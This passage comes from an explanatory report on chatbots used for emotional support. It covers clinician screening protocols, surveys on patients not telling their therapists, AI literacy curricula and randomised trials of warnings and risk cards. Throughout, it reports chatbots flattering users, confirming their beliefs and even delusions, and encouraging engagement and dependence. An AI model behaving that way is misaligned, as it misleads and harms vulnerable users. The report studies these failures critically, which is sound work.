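Then the counsellor asks whether the student has ever talked to the chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The student has not, but the counsellor still asks about suicidal thoughts in the usual way, because a person can have them without telling a chatbot. Hudon and colleagues insist on this separate assessment.

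Finally, the counsellor and the student agree on a plan. The student may use the chatbot to rehearse what to say to her flatmate, provided she then says it. The APA gives a similar example of a socially anxious patient who practises introductions with a chatbot before trying them with people. If the student thinks of hurting herself, she will ring a crisis line. If she has three bad nights in a row, she will ring her sister and the counselling service. The counsellor will ask again in a fortnight and invites her to bring along a chatbot conversation.

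Unlike an hour's class, this discussion lets the counsellor learn why the student uses the chatbot, choose the facts that bear on her case, and help her find an alternative. But the counsellor is still not there when the student is alone with her phone late at night.

Other clients need a different plan. For someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, even a question that looks harmless may be part of the compulsion to seek reassurance from a chatbot. For a patient in acute psychosis, the student's advice about privacy and rehearsal would not address the main danger. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a case report, advises clinicians to consider agreeing a digital safety plan that restricts access to chatbots during acute psychosis.

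### What therapists do not hear

Many people who use chatbots for mental health support do not discuss it with their therapist. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 Belgian psychology students and 276 members of the general public who had used chatbots in this way. Of the 42 students who were or had been in treatment, 35 had not told their therapist. In the general public sample, 71 of the 111 users currently in treatment had not told their therapist, and neither had 92 of the 105 treated earlier.

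The 64% figure for current patients is the most useful of the three because people whose treatment had ended may have had nothing to disclose during it. Most participants had been using chatbots for mental health for a year or less, and half of the 42 students were former patients. Both samples were volunteers, recruited through course credits, social media, articles and lectures. The survey did not ask whether a therapist had ever raised the subject, so it cannot show how many would have answered honestly if asked.

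American evidence supports the same conclusion but is less direct. In the survey by McBain and colleagues, 28.0% of young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told a friend about it, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult, a group that included parents, teachers and physicians. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Parallel Consultation* that the survey had no separate question about doctors, so the 16.4% is not a rate of disclosure to doctors. They add that some users who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health probably had a chance to mention the chatbot and did not.

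The American Psychological Association (APA) survey of psychologists appears to contradict all this. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% said their patients were using AI. According to the APA's own release, *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*, the association invited more than 22,000 licensed psychologists in April 2026 and received 1,242 responses, a completion rate it puts at 6.3%. Of the respondents, 39% had talked with patients who used AI to diagnose themselves, and 35% had patients who used it as an additional mental health professional.

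The American and Belgian results can both be right, because these are percentages of psychologists, and a psychologist is counted if even one patient mentions using a chatbot. Suppose each psychologist has ten patients who use chatbots for support, and each patient independently has a 15% chance of mentioning it. The chance that none of the ten mentions it is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. About 80% of psychologists would therefore hear about chatbot use from at least one patient, even though 85% of the patients didn't mention it.

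The same caution applies to the survey's findings on benefit and harm. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had patients who felt supported or validated, 41% had patients who used chatbots to reinforce healthy coping, 36% had seen some dependence develop, and 15% had seen distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, so they don't show what share of patients were affected. The response rate was also low, and psychologists with notable experiences to report may have been more likely to answer.

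Clinicians may not be ready to have these conversations either. In early 2026, more than 2,000 psychiatrists in the United States and Canada answered a survey by the American Psychiatric Association (a separate organisation from the American Psychological Association). *Survey of APA Members About AI Use in Practice* (2026) reports that 80% were very or moderately concerned that mental health professionals lack adequate training in AI. A counsellor who doesn't know about sycophancy can still ask what the student uses the chatbot for, but can't explain why it sided with the student.

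### Guidance from Israel and Australia

*Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider*, a policy brief by Israeli researchers, starts from the premise that the public already uses general-purpose chatbots as mental health services. It gives users four questions to ask themselves: whether they are remembering that the empathy is simulated, whether they have removed names, whether the chat is replacing a conversation they should have with a person, and whether they have verified any diagnosis or medical advice. The questions are sensible, but the people who most need to ask the third will find it the hardest to answer honestly.

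The brief recommends a protocol called SAFE AI for clinicians who want to use a chatbot in therapy. The clinician first screens out patients with active psychosis or severe dissociation, then explains the tool and obtains consent. During the session, the clinician mediates and corrects the chatbot's output, and afterwards discusses with the patient how the chatbot affected them and the therapeutic relationship. The protocol provides far more supervision than people have when they use a chatbot at home.

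The brief also recommends that governments act in two stages. The first is public literacy campaigns and clear labelling of AI under existing consumer law. The campaigns should explain how a chatbot's constant agreement can shift a person's judgment over time, as well as the more familiar problems of privacy and invented facts. In the second, governments would set standards that cover general-purpose chatbots and make companies liable for harm. Because flattery keeps users engaged, the researchers also want independent auditors to check how often a chatbot flatters and whether it still detects a crisis late in a long conversation.

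Krome and Guy wrote an Australian handbook for organisations that provide digital mental health tools. Its framework of 13 questions, described in *Governance-ready AI in mental health* (Balcombe, De Leo and colleagues, 2026), treats these tools as safety-critical additions to care. If the student's counselling service wanted to offer a chatbot to people on its waiting list, it would have to name a clinician with the power to veto the tool, keep users' data under sovereign control, and audit whether the tool works equally well for different demographic groups. It would also have to keep monitoring users across many sessions after launch to catch dependence that builds up gradually. The framework is meant for organisations deploying a tool, so it does not cover the chatbot the student chose on her own.

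Other Australian publications put more emphasis on what AI could add to scarce services. The Black Dog Institute's *AI in Mental Health Roundtable Report* (2026) lists early intervention, personalised treatment and greater workforce capacity among the opportunities. *Artificial intelligence assisted mental healthcare* (2026), an article in the journal of Australia's college of general practitioners, notes that fewer than half of the Australians who need mental health care receive it, and argues that AI could help. These are the views of a research institute and individual doctors and, like the Canadian and Israeli proposals, they do not bind any profession.

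### Avoiding chatbots as therapy, or using them more safely

Advice to avoid chatbots as therapy is clear and easy to remember. A work group that the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy set up in 2026 gives a good reason for it: a model may receive a patient's every word and still "have nothing at stake in what happens next". But many users, like the student, never decided to replace a therapist. She would probably think a warning about psychotherapy was meant for somebody else.

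Alongside its 2026 survey, the American Psychological Association announced a public guide to safer chatbot use. It recommends that users ask the chatbot for strategies consistent with research-backed therapies, prompt it to challenge their thinking, limit use so that it does not interfere with sleep or friendships, and verify health information with a practitioner. eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health* lists organising one's thoughts and preparing for an appointment among the suitable uses.

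This approach has weaknesses too. People who turn to a chatbot because they cannot get an appointment have no practitioner to check with. Users will ask a chatbot to challenge them only if they want to be challenged, and at two in the morning the student wants comfort. A list of good uses may also reassure people whose use is already harmful. Still, the two kinds of advice are compatible, and the APA gives both. It seems sensible to tell people firmly not to rely on a chatbot for a diagnosis, a change of medication or help in a crisis, and to teach them safer habits for the everyday conversations they will have anyway.

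How clinicians and companies deliver a warning may matter as much as its content. Kahlon and colleagues describe interviews in which users said a chatbot's safety messages felt like rejection when they were at their lowest, and one had begun to censor what they wrote. A therapist who responds to a disclosure with a list of dangers might have the same effect. The review therefore supports asking about benefits before concerns and returning to the subject at later sessions.

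Nobody appears to have tested whether any of this guidance makes people safer. Kahlon and colleagues classify the advice to ask patients about chatbots as expert opinion, not yet shown to improve psychiatric outcomes. Hudon and colleagues state that AWARE is unvalidated, and the Israeli brief calls for funding to validate SAFE AI. Meanwhile, *Navigating AI in Mental Health Care and Psychotherapy* proposes another framework, GUIDE. The APA describes the suggestions in its public guide as evidence-based, but evidence that sycophancy distorts judgment does not show that people who read the guide will ask chatbots to disagree with them.

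A trial would not be difficult to design. Researchers could randomly assign clinics either to ask new clients about chatbots or to carry on as usual, then compare the two groups three months later. They could easily count how many clients had disclosed their chatbot use, but they would also need to find out whether clients used chatbots differently and whom they contacted when in distress. Existing experiments on boundary warnings, described later, mostly ask participants to imagine what they would do.

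## What AI literacy programmes teach about emotional use

Clinicians can advise only their patients, so most users will learn about chatbots from schools, charities and public bodies, if at all. A programme on emotional use could teach how a model produces text, why its replies flatter people and keep them talking, how to notice one's own dependence, and when and how to reach human help. Tench (2026) observes in *Agency-Centered Framework for AI Literacy* that most programmes concentrate on how the technology works and how to use it well. Tench, who works at Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving, thinks people also need to understand their own values and goals and the business models behind these products.

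### Frameworks for schools

The main new framework in Europe is the AI Literacy (AILit) Framework for primary and secondary schools, which the European Commission and the OECD presented on 18 June 2026, according to the Commission's *New AI Literacy Framework helps schools prepare learners*. It is not binding, but it contributes to PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which education ministries tend to care about. PISA will assess media and AI literacy for the first time in 2029.

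The AILit Framework lists 19 competences, with a classroom activity for each at basic, intermediate and advanced level. None of the competences is about companionship, emotional reliance or finding human help. The closest material is an advanced activity on persuasion, in which pupils study screenshots of chatbots and discuss how "'streak' counts, character names or overly-agreeable responses" might be engineered to keep people engaged. A teacher could use it unchanged in a lesson on companion chatbots. In a basic activity, pupils sort problems into types and discuss whether AI could help with them. The problems include predicting the weather, detecting plagiarism and comforting a friend. In the last example the pupil gives the comfort, and the activity doesn't cover where pupils might seek it for themselves.

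One competence covers anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human feelings or understanding to a machine. Pupils learn to spot misleading phrases such as "AI understands" and replace them with accurate descriptions. This is worth teaching, though a user who describes a chatbot accurately can still miss it when it is unavailable.

The text around the competences has more on emotional use. The German edition, OECD and European Union's *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), includes a page on mistaking AI for people. It asks parents and teachers to correct the beliefs that AI knows everything, gives suitable advice in every situation and can have real relationships. Under critical thinking, it asks learners to consider how chatbots may affect their mental health, especially if the chatbots seem human and learners use them for emotional support. Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners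 for the Age of AI*, explains that people consulted on the draft had asked for more on well-being, and that the final version gives more weight to healthy boundaries and to deciding when not to use AI. However, little of this appears in the 57 activities, where a busy teacher is likely to start, so a school could run them all without discussing pupils who talk to a chatbot every night.

The AILit Framework builds partly on two 2024 frameworks, one for students and one for teachers, from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education. The student framework has twelve competencies, grouped under a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design. Again, none is about companionship or emotional reliance. A teacher could cover both subjects under "human agency" or "safe and responsible use", but would have to think of doing so.

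Many teachers would also need help with such a lesson. According to the OECD and European Union, just under 40% of teachers in OECD school systems had received training on AI in 2024. Even teachers with this training may not feel ready to lead a discussion in which a 14-year-old might mention self-harm.

### Materials made for emotional use

Letters to Strangers, a youth mental health charity, has produced a much more specific online guide. The guide's main teaching chapter, *tips for navigating AI*, is for young people, with a part for parents and teachers. Readers go through it at their own pace, and it ends with a worksheet that takes about ten minutes. The chapter covers all four kinds of content, including two for which the AILit Framework has no separate competence.

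| Content | AILit competences and activities | Letters to Strangers guide |
|---|---|---|
| How the model produces text | Pupils explain outputs as patterns in data | A demonstration of next-word prediction |
| Why it flatters and keeps users talking | One advanced activity on persuasive features | How training rewards agreement, and prompts that invite disagreement |
| Noticing one's own dependence | No dedicated competence | A six-statement self-check and regular questions to answer with a friend |
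| When and how to reach human help | No dedicated competence | Ways to open a conversation with a friend or therapist |

The guide explains prediction with an unfinished sentence about the capital of Australia. The model gives "Canberra" a probability of 71% and "Sydney" 21%, and picks the likelier word, which happens to be correct and which anyone can check. When a user asks whether she is all right, there is often no fact to check, and the model predicts what a supportive reply would sound like. Explaining this difference takes a few lines and adds a point to the technical lesson that a lesson about essays would miss.

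The guide adapts a social media addiction scale to help readers notice dependence on chatbots. Readers rate, for example, how often they have felt an urge to use the chatbot more, used it to forget personal problems, or tried and failed to cut down. No score counts as addiction, but many answers of "often" are a reason to consider a change. The guide also draws on the psychiatrist Marlynn Wei's account of "drift", in which long conversations with AI gradually alter what people believe and whom they turn to. Drift is easy to miss in oneself, so the guide advises readers to repeat the questions regularly with a friend.

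The material on seeking help from other people starts with the reasons people avoid it, such as fear of being a burden. Readers can ask the chatbot to help them plan how to raise a problem with a friend, or choose the most pressing worry and leave the rest for later. Another tip is to ask it for hotline numbers and then check them, since it may invent some. That would be a poor plan in a crisis, when a person needs a number that has already been checked.

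The guide has other weaknesses. Its advice on prompts rests on research about factual questions and business strategy. For example, it cites a *Harvard Business Review* study of strategic choices in which changing the order of the options reduced bias by 19%, but a quarrel with a flatmate is a different kind of problem. The guide also wrongly states that the Kids Online Safety Act, a US bill, became law in 2024. In the foreword, *welcome to the digital emotional literacy guide!*, Letters to Strangers says that more than half of American teenagers regularly use chatbots for emotional support, whereas Pew found that 12% had ever done so. The charity acknowledges that the long-term effects of such use are unknown. It gives no figures on how many people have used the guide or whether it changed their habits.

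Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families and schools on technology, offers shorter lessons, meant to take about twenty minutes. One lesson in its AI series for pupils aged about 11 to 18 covers chatbots and friendship, and asks pupils to consider how relationships with chatbots might affect people. The lessons fit easily into a school day, but leave little time for pupils to examine their own habits or plan whom they would call.

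Nevada's 2025 act restricting AI therapy also requires the state to publish guidance for the public on using AI safely. This guidance could help adults, whom school programmes miss. But a man who confides in a chatbot after his divorce has no particular reason to visit a government website, so he may never see it. Doctors could hand out the guidance, or chatbots could link to it, so that people see it closer to when they use a chatbot.

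EU law requires employers to support workplace training in AI literacy. The European think tank interface reports that there is no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what the law requires.

### An exercise on flattery

In an exercise in the Letters to Strangers guide, readers compare a chatbot's answers to the same question framed in different ways. In the first-person version, a user who is sure that a coworker is sabotaging him asks the chatbot to confirm it, and the chatbot agrees. The guide recommends describing the situation in the third person instead.

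Suppose a tutor adapts this for a class that includes the twenty-year-old student who has quarrelled with her flatmate. The student first tells a chatbot that her flatmate is selfish about the kitchen and asks, "I'm right, aren't I?" She then opens a new chat, with memory turned off so that the first version cannot affect the reply, and writes that two flatmates disagree about a kitchen and one thinks the other is selfish. In both replies, she underlines every sentence that takes a side and every question about what the other flatmate might think.

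Next, the class guesses which precautions reduce flattery. The guide lists four that do not work: claiming to be an expert, keeping the message short, adding more background, and asking the chatbot to be truthful. For the last of these, it cites a *New York Times* investigation of a man who asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than fifty times and was reassured every time. The student then uses two requests the guide recommends, asking the chatbot to argue her flatmate's side before answering and to list what it cannot know from her account.

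Finally, she asks the chatbot to summarise the quarrel without solving it, and uses the summary to write to her flatmate. Without this step, she would only have learned to get better advice from it, which is useful but might well lead her to consult it more.

The guide shows prepared replies, so its readers always see the chatbot flatter the user. Students in a live class may not see this, because models' replies vary from one attempt to the next and some models may answer both versions sensibly. A student who sees no difference may conclude that her own chatbot never flatters her, so the tutor should have several students try each version.

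### What thirteen young adults wanted

Most of these materials are written as if users' needs were already known. Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)*, instead asked thirteen Asian, Black and Hispanic or Latino people aged 18 to 24 to design better support. All used chatbots at least weekly for some purpose, and twelve had used them for mental health, three of them hardly ever.

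The workshop took place over two days in a large city on the American West Coast in summer 2026. On the first day, participants held two 15-minute conversations with ChatGPT. In one they asked about problems that another young person of colour might bring to it, and in the other they explored when it would push back. The researchers waited until the second day to teach participants about harmful chatbot behaviour, to avoid influencing their first impressions. Four teams then drew storyboards and mock-ups of the features they wanted.

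Participants complained most about generic advice. An Asian international student described burnout tied to her parents' sacrifices and got suggestions about self-care, which she felt turned a family and cultural matter into an "individual problem". Another participant objected to being told to open up to a friend, because this assumed a culture in which people talk easily about mental health. The same objection applies to literacy lessons that end with "talk to someone you trust", since some users turn to chatbots because the people they trust don't discuss mental health.

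One team designed a questionnaire about ethnicity, immigration history, household and values, whose answers the chatbot would save and use in later conversations. Another proposed a regular summary of how a person had used AI for support, with small weekly tasks such as having dinner with a friend. Participants also wanted the chatbot to state its limits at the start. In one test, ChatGPT had offered a grieving user techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, then switched to crisis resources several messages later. Participants disagreed about how much support the chatbot should give. One argued that imperfect help was better than none for people without insurance or with abusive families, while another wanted the chatbot to direct users to human care as soon as possible.

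The designs and discussions also exposed gaps in what participants knew. They worried much more about friends gossiping than about companies storing data, and one said that what you tell a chatbot "just stays there". The questionnaire would gather the kind of information that people are advised to keep private. Several participants treated a refusal as something to get round by rewording the request. Some wanted a chatbot to act like a counsellor but also to tell them whether they were right or wrong, which counsellors don't usually do.

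Jeon and colleagues conclude from these gaps that lessons should combine AI literacy with mental health literacy, meaning knowledge of what different kinds of help are for. These lessons would teach users to ask themselves what they want from a conversation, what the chatbot needs to know, and what they can leave out. For example, a user could explain that her family does not discuss mental health, but leave out her family's name and her town. The researchers also suggest a simple grid that separates what AI can do from what it is allowed to do, so that users don't mistake a safety limit for a technical fault. These proposals come mainly from the researchers. Participants asked less for teaching than for young people to be able to discuss their chatbot use with friends without shame.

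The workshop had thirteen volunteers, too few to show how common any of these views are. Its most interesting result for literacy teaching may be the response of the one participant who used chatbots for mental health almost daily. She said she would be much more careful about privacy and would treat AI as "a tool I control, not a diary I trust", but that her overall use would not decrease. If she did what she said, this might be a success for a course aimed at safer use, though not for one aimed at reducing use.

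### Whether literacy shifts the burden to users

Critics object that literacy programmes make users responsible for dangers that companies created. At an OECD event on education, a young speaker, Khadija Taufiq, said that adults place a heavy burden on learners by expecting them to police their own use of AI, according to redasadki.me's *OECD Digital Education Outlook 2026* (2026). Taufiq was talking about students who let AI do their thinking, but the objection is stronger for emotional support, because only the company can change how its chatbot is trained. A lonely user who has been taught about chatbot flattery must still resist it when she is least able to, and if she fails, the company can point out that she was warned.

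Some organisations that promote AI literacy also want developers to make safer products. The OECD (2026) compares AI for young children to the blunt scissors schools give them, and wants products for this age group not to manipulate emotions or pose as friends. Finnegan (2026), in *Supporting Young People's Well-Being in an Age of AI*, writes for the AILit team that developers must be accountable for making tools that do not exploit young people's sensitivities. The workshop participants wanted more control over their conversations, but still expected the chatbot to support them properly.

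Defenders of literacy can reply that rules cannot cover every conversation. Legislators can require a chatbot to refer a suicidal user to a crisis line, but they cannot decide in advance whether a student who complains about her flatmate needs sympathy or disagreement, since that depends on facts about her life that neither they nor the chatbot have. Users can also get round rules. Letters to Strangers cites research on Australia's social media ban for under-16s, in which most 14- and 15-year-olds were still on the platforms and 75% found the restrictions very easy to get round. A user who leaves a well-regulated chatbot for a worse one can still use what she learned from a literacy programme.

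This reply justifies teaching people to judge advice about their own lives, but not teaching millions of teenagers to resist a streak counter that the company could remove. When a feature harms nearly everyone, changing it once is cheaper and more reliable than any lesson. A user usually has to rely on her own judgment when the right answer depends on her, because nobody else is there.

The reply also doesn't show that lessons improve anyone's judgment. Letters to Strangers reports a study that followed AI users for several weeks. People in the study who fully understood that companies could store or expose their data kept using chatbots. The charity says this was because other support was too expensive, too far away or too hard to ask for. If so, these users already knew what a privacy lesson would teach them but had no other support within reach.

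## Experiments that measure trust and intentions

Letters to Strangers' report of people who understood the privacy risks and kept using AI came from a study that followed existing users. Randomised trials can test a lesson more directly. Three recent ones, with 1,860 participants between them, tried an animation about ChatGPT, a set of cards describing AI's risks, and short safety messages in the description of an imaginary chatbot. All three changed people's trust or intentions. It is much less certain that they would have changed anyone's behaviour, because participants answered the questions in the same sitting and nobody followed them afterwards. (Reminders, flattery labels and longer courses have their own sections.)

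### Learning which questions to ask

Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025), in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, tested two short lessons on Australian adults who had used ChatGPT in the past six months and had no university education. The researchers chose this group because its members are more likely to struggle with health information. A member of the public proposed the research question, and six others helped write the lessons.

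The researchers randomly assigned participants to watch a 3-minute-40-second animation, look through seven images with the same content laid out like an Instagram post, or, as a control, read a government infographic on healthy eating. Participants then rated seven health questions from 1 ("definitely avoid" asking ChatGPT) to 5 ("definitely try"). Four were general knowledge questions, such as what gout is. The other three were requests for personal advice that normally needs a clinician, such as whether an uncle with gout should take corticosteroids, and the researchers classed these as higher-risk. They analysed answers from 592 people.

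| Average score | Control | Images | Animation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask higher-risk questions (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.69 | 2.42 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1–5) | 3.89 | 3.90 | 3.94 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0–5) | 3.14 | 3.7 | 4.13 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1–5) | 3.17 | 2.84 | 2.58 |

The result in the second row is the most encouraging because it is close to how calibrated trust should look in practice. After the lesson, participants were as willing as before to ask ChatGPT what gout is. A lesson that only frightened them would have lowered their intentions to ask questions of every kind.

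The standard deviations for higher-risk questions were 1.02 in the animation group and 0.99 in the control group, which gives a pooled value of about 1.0. The effect of the animation is therefore:

*d* = (2.42 − 3.12) / 1.0 = −0.7

This effect is between medium and large. If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 76% of those who watched the animation would fall below the control group's average. The images had a smaller effect, about −0.4. Some of this difference may come from viewing time, since the animation group had to stay on the page for the whole film and the others for only a minute.

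The hypothetical course described earlier lost half its effect at each step. In this experiment the effect hardly shrank: judging from the standard errors, it was roughly 0.8 for knowledge, about 0.65 for trust and 0.7 for intention. Perhaps people act on such lessons more readily than the hypothetical case assumed. Another possible explanation is that the measures overlap. The images included examples of questions to try or avoid, and the intention scale ran from "avoid" to "try". Ayre and colleagues say the intention scores reflect people's ability to apply what they had learned to new scenarios, so the scores partly test comprehension. A woman could correctly mark "definitely avoid" for interpreting a blood test and still paste her own results into ChatGPT when they arrive after the surgery has closed.

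None of the seven questions concerned emotional support, and the lesson would need substantial rewriting to cover it. The animation teaches people to sort questions by type, for example that "What is gout?" is fairly safe and "Should my uncle take this drug?" is not. Conversations about feelings are nearly all personal, so the same rule would advise against almost all of them. The risk of dependence also does not lie in any single question, since a student's fortieth message about her flatmate may be worded much like her first.

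It is also unclear who would watch the film without a reward, since the researchers recruited participants from a commercial panel whose members earn points for surveys. They acknowledge that the animation might not compete with all the other content about ChatGPT on social media, and suggest making shorter videos, using humour, or showing it in doctors' clinics.

### Risk cards and the appeal of company

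*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) covers a subject closer to emotional support. Its preregistered experiment compared detailed risk information with the one-line disclaimer that chatbots usually carry. Of 500 American adults, 116 saw only the disclaimer. The other 384 first went through a series of cards. Each card named a risk, gave an example of a bad reply to a health question and explained what was wrong with it. In one example, a user says she and her partner want to start a family, and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

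The researchers made four versions of the cards. Two described the risks of AI in general, and two described risks specific to health. In each pair, one version also explained why the risks arise, for instance because a model generates text by probability and often cannot trace its sources. This let the researchers test whether explaining how AI works adds anything to a list of risks.

All participants then read the same five scripted conversations, in which someone asked a chatbot about prediabetes, months of low mood, loneliness, arthritis or healthy eating. The lonely user had moved to a new city six months earlier and spent most evenings alone. The chatbot replied that the comfort of being around people who already know you takes time to rebuild, and asked what the user missed most. ChatGPT had written the replies, so they were plausible examples of what such users receive.

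The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from an average of 3.13 out of 5 to 2.73 (*d* = −0.45). Cards about health lowered it by 0.26 more than general ones did. Explaining the mechanisms made a difference of 0.21, which was not statistically significant. This result is mildly disappointing for courses that begin with how a language model works, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that such explanations are useless.

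Zhou and colleagues had also predicted that the cards would make people more confident in deciding when to use a chatbot. Confidence barely changed, falling from 3.97 to 3.85. In their written comments, many participants said one should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how.

For each type of conversation, the researchers also asked participants how comfortable they would feel using a chatbot and, separately, a search engine. The preference for the chatbot is the first rating minus the second. The table shows how much the cards changed that preference. The interval is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, and *p* is the chance of a difference at least this large if the cards had no effect. By convention, a result is statistically significant if *p* is below .05.

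| Use | Change in preference for the chatbot (*d*) | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with a condition or impairment | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.10 | .008 |
| Medical questions | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 | .006 |
| Therapeutic support | −0.25 | −0.44 to −0.04 | .055 |
| Healthy lifestyle | −0.11 | −0.30 to +0.09 | .441 |
| Emotional companionship | −0.07 | −0.26 to +0.14 | .596 |

The result for therapeutic support is borderline. The effect is nearly as large as for medical questions and its confidence interval excludes zero, but the test the researchers relied on, which compares ranks instead of averages, narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance. The effect for companionship is close to zero. Companionship was the only use for which participants in every group preferred the chatbot, whether or not they had seen the cards.

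The researchers compared chatbots with web search, not with people, so the results do not show that warnings fail to work on lonely people. A list of web pages is a reasonable alternative for someone who wants to know what prediabetes is, but a poor one for someone who wants company. A lonely person could lose much of their trust in chatbots and still prefer one to Google. To find out whether the cards would send anyone back to a friend, the researchers would have had to ask about calling a friend. Preference is also a difference between two ratings, so it would not change if the cards made people less comfortable with both by the same amount.

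The contrast between medical questions and companionship is also weaker than it looks, because the two intervals overlap considerably and the paper reports no direct test of whether one effect was larger than the other. The researchers' explanation is still plausible. They suggest that people judge medical answers by their accuracy, which the cards called into doubt, but value a companion for being available and nonjudgmental. One participant objected to the warnings about human-like chatbots, writing, "I wouldn't use my chatGPT at all if it DIDN'T seem so humanlike".

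### Who learned from the cards

Before the experiment, participants answered two questions that tested their AI literacy. One was about how a large language model produces text, and the other was about how to treat the information it gives (the correct answer was to check it against other credible sources). The average score was 1.08 out of 2. Among participants who saw only the disclaimer, the lowest scorers trusted chatbots most and were the most confident about when to use them.

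The researchers then tested for moderation, which means that the size of an effect depends on some other characteristic, here literacy. The statistical model adds a term for each correct answer. On the trust scale this term was 0.31. The average effect of the cards was about −0.40 points, so one can estimate the effect for a person with a given score:

effect on trust = −0.40 + 0.31 × (correct answers − 1.08)

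The cards lowered trust by about 0.7 points for people with no correct answers, 0.4 for those with one, and only 0.1 for those with two. This brought the least informed people closer to the level of trust that better-informed people already had. The pattern makes sense if the cards mostly told better-informed people what they already knew.

For confidence, the corresponding term was 0.42 and the average effect was about −0.12. By the same arithmetic, people who got both answers right gained about 0.3 points of confidence, while those who got neither right lost about 0.6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a warning may help only people who already know something about AI to decide when to use a chatbot. This supports teaching people before warning them. But the low scorers had started out the most confident despite knowing the least, so some of them may have been right to become less sure.

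The evidence for this finding is limited. The researchers did not randomly assign literacy, so something else, such as education, could explain the result. They also measured literacy with only two multiple-choice questions. The paper reports ten such tests, of which three were significant, and a strict correction for ten tests would lower the threshold from .05 to .005. The result for confidence would still be significant (*p* = .001), but the result for trust would not (*p* = .033). Finally, the researchers asked people how confident they were in their decisions but did not check whether the decisions were good. A better test would teach a random half of the participants how chatbots work, then show everyone the cards and ask them to make choices that an expert could mark.

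The written comments suggest another obstacle, which is that some participants thought the examples did not apply to them. One paid $20 a month for ChatGPT and so assumed that the bad replies came from an inferior product. Another worried only about other users. People who have had hundreds of pleasant conversations with a chatbot may understandably trust that experience more than a card.

### When the questions repeat the warning

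*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the only one of the three experiments that was entirely about emotional support. The researchers asked 768 college students in China to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep, study pressure and emotions. Everyone read the same basic description, to which the researchers added a privacy assurance, a boundary warning, both or neither, with 192 students in each group. The privacy assurance said that the chatbot would collect little personal information, protect what it did collect and explain how it handled the data. This 2 × 2 design let the researchers test what each message does alone and whether the two work better together.

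| Average rating (1–5) | Neither message | Privacy only | Warning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived privacy protection | 3.34 | 3.92 | 3.39 | 4.04 |
| Awareness of the chatbot's limits | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.97 | 4.05 |
| Calibrated trust | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Intention to use it safely | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Risk of overreliance | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

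With both messages, the rated risk of overreliance fell from 3.10 to 2.42 (*d* ≈ −0.9), and the intention to seek professional help rose by about as much. These are large effects for a few sentences of text, and most of the change came from the boundary warning. If a warning had the same effect on a real chatbot, there would be a strong case for requiring one by law.

The questions resemble the warning, so students who had read it a few minutes earlier knew the sensible answer when asked about seeking help. The warning stated that the chatbot was no substitute for diagnosis, psychotherapy, crisis intervention or medical treatment, and that students should contact qualified professionals or emergency services if distress was severe or urgent. The researchers then measured help-seeking by asking whether students would contact qualified professionals, campus counselling or emergency services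 if distress became severe.

The overlap is worse for some outcomes than for others. The measure of awareness of limits, whether students understood that the chatbot was not a substitute for qualified care, almost repeats the warning. The wording on help-seeking changes little except "should" to "would". The questions on overreliance go somewhat further and cover, for example, whether the student might put off getting help because the chatbot seemed helpful, which the warning had not mentioned. Even so, all four of these questions concern the difference between a chatbot's advice and a professional's, which was the point of the warning.

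The privacy assurance offers a rough check because it did not mention professionals. Adding it to the warning lowered rated overreliance from 2.66 to 2.42 and raised help-seeking from 3.77 to 3.96. These differences, of about 0.3 standard deviations each, cannot come from repeating the message. Students might think more carefully about a chatbot that is open about its data, or there might be a halo effect, in which a product that seems responsible gets better ratings on everything. A less suggestive question would help to show which explanation is right. Researchers could describe three weeks of low mood, ask students to write down what they would do that evening, and count how many mentioned a counsellor unprompted.

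"Calibrated trust" is an odd thing to measure here because the chatbot did not exist, so students' trust could not be compared with its actual reliability. The questions measured whether students saw the chatbot as useful but limited. That is a reasonable attitude to most chatbots, but a student could hold it and still be badly wrong about what a particular product would say to someone in a crisis.

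The two messages also made students more willing to use the chatbot. Intended "safe use", meaning occasional use as a supplement for general support, rose from 3.28 to 4.00. Zhang and colleagues insist that such messages should not be used to encourage greater use, but a company would almost certainly notice that they do encourage it. Greater use need not be harmful, since a student with exam nerves may well benefit. But if Shi and colleagues are right that most people drift into dependence from ordinary uses, a message that makes the first conversation feel safe could increase the number who eventually rely on the chatbot too much. The privacy assurance in the experiment was part of the story, and a real one would be good for students only if the company kept it.

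Participants in *But it sounded confident*, an experiment on medical advice, saw an answer as well as a disclaimer. The disclaimers had mixed effects on people's willingness to seek a second opinion, depending on the symptoms, and the researchers concluded that they were not a reliable safeguard. Trust depended most on the accuracy of the advice. Zhang's students saw the warning without a reply, whereas users of a real chatbot would see it beside several warm paragraphs about their own problem.

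### From intention to behaviour

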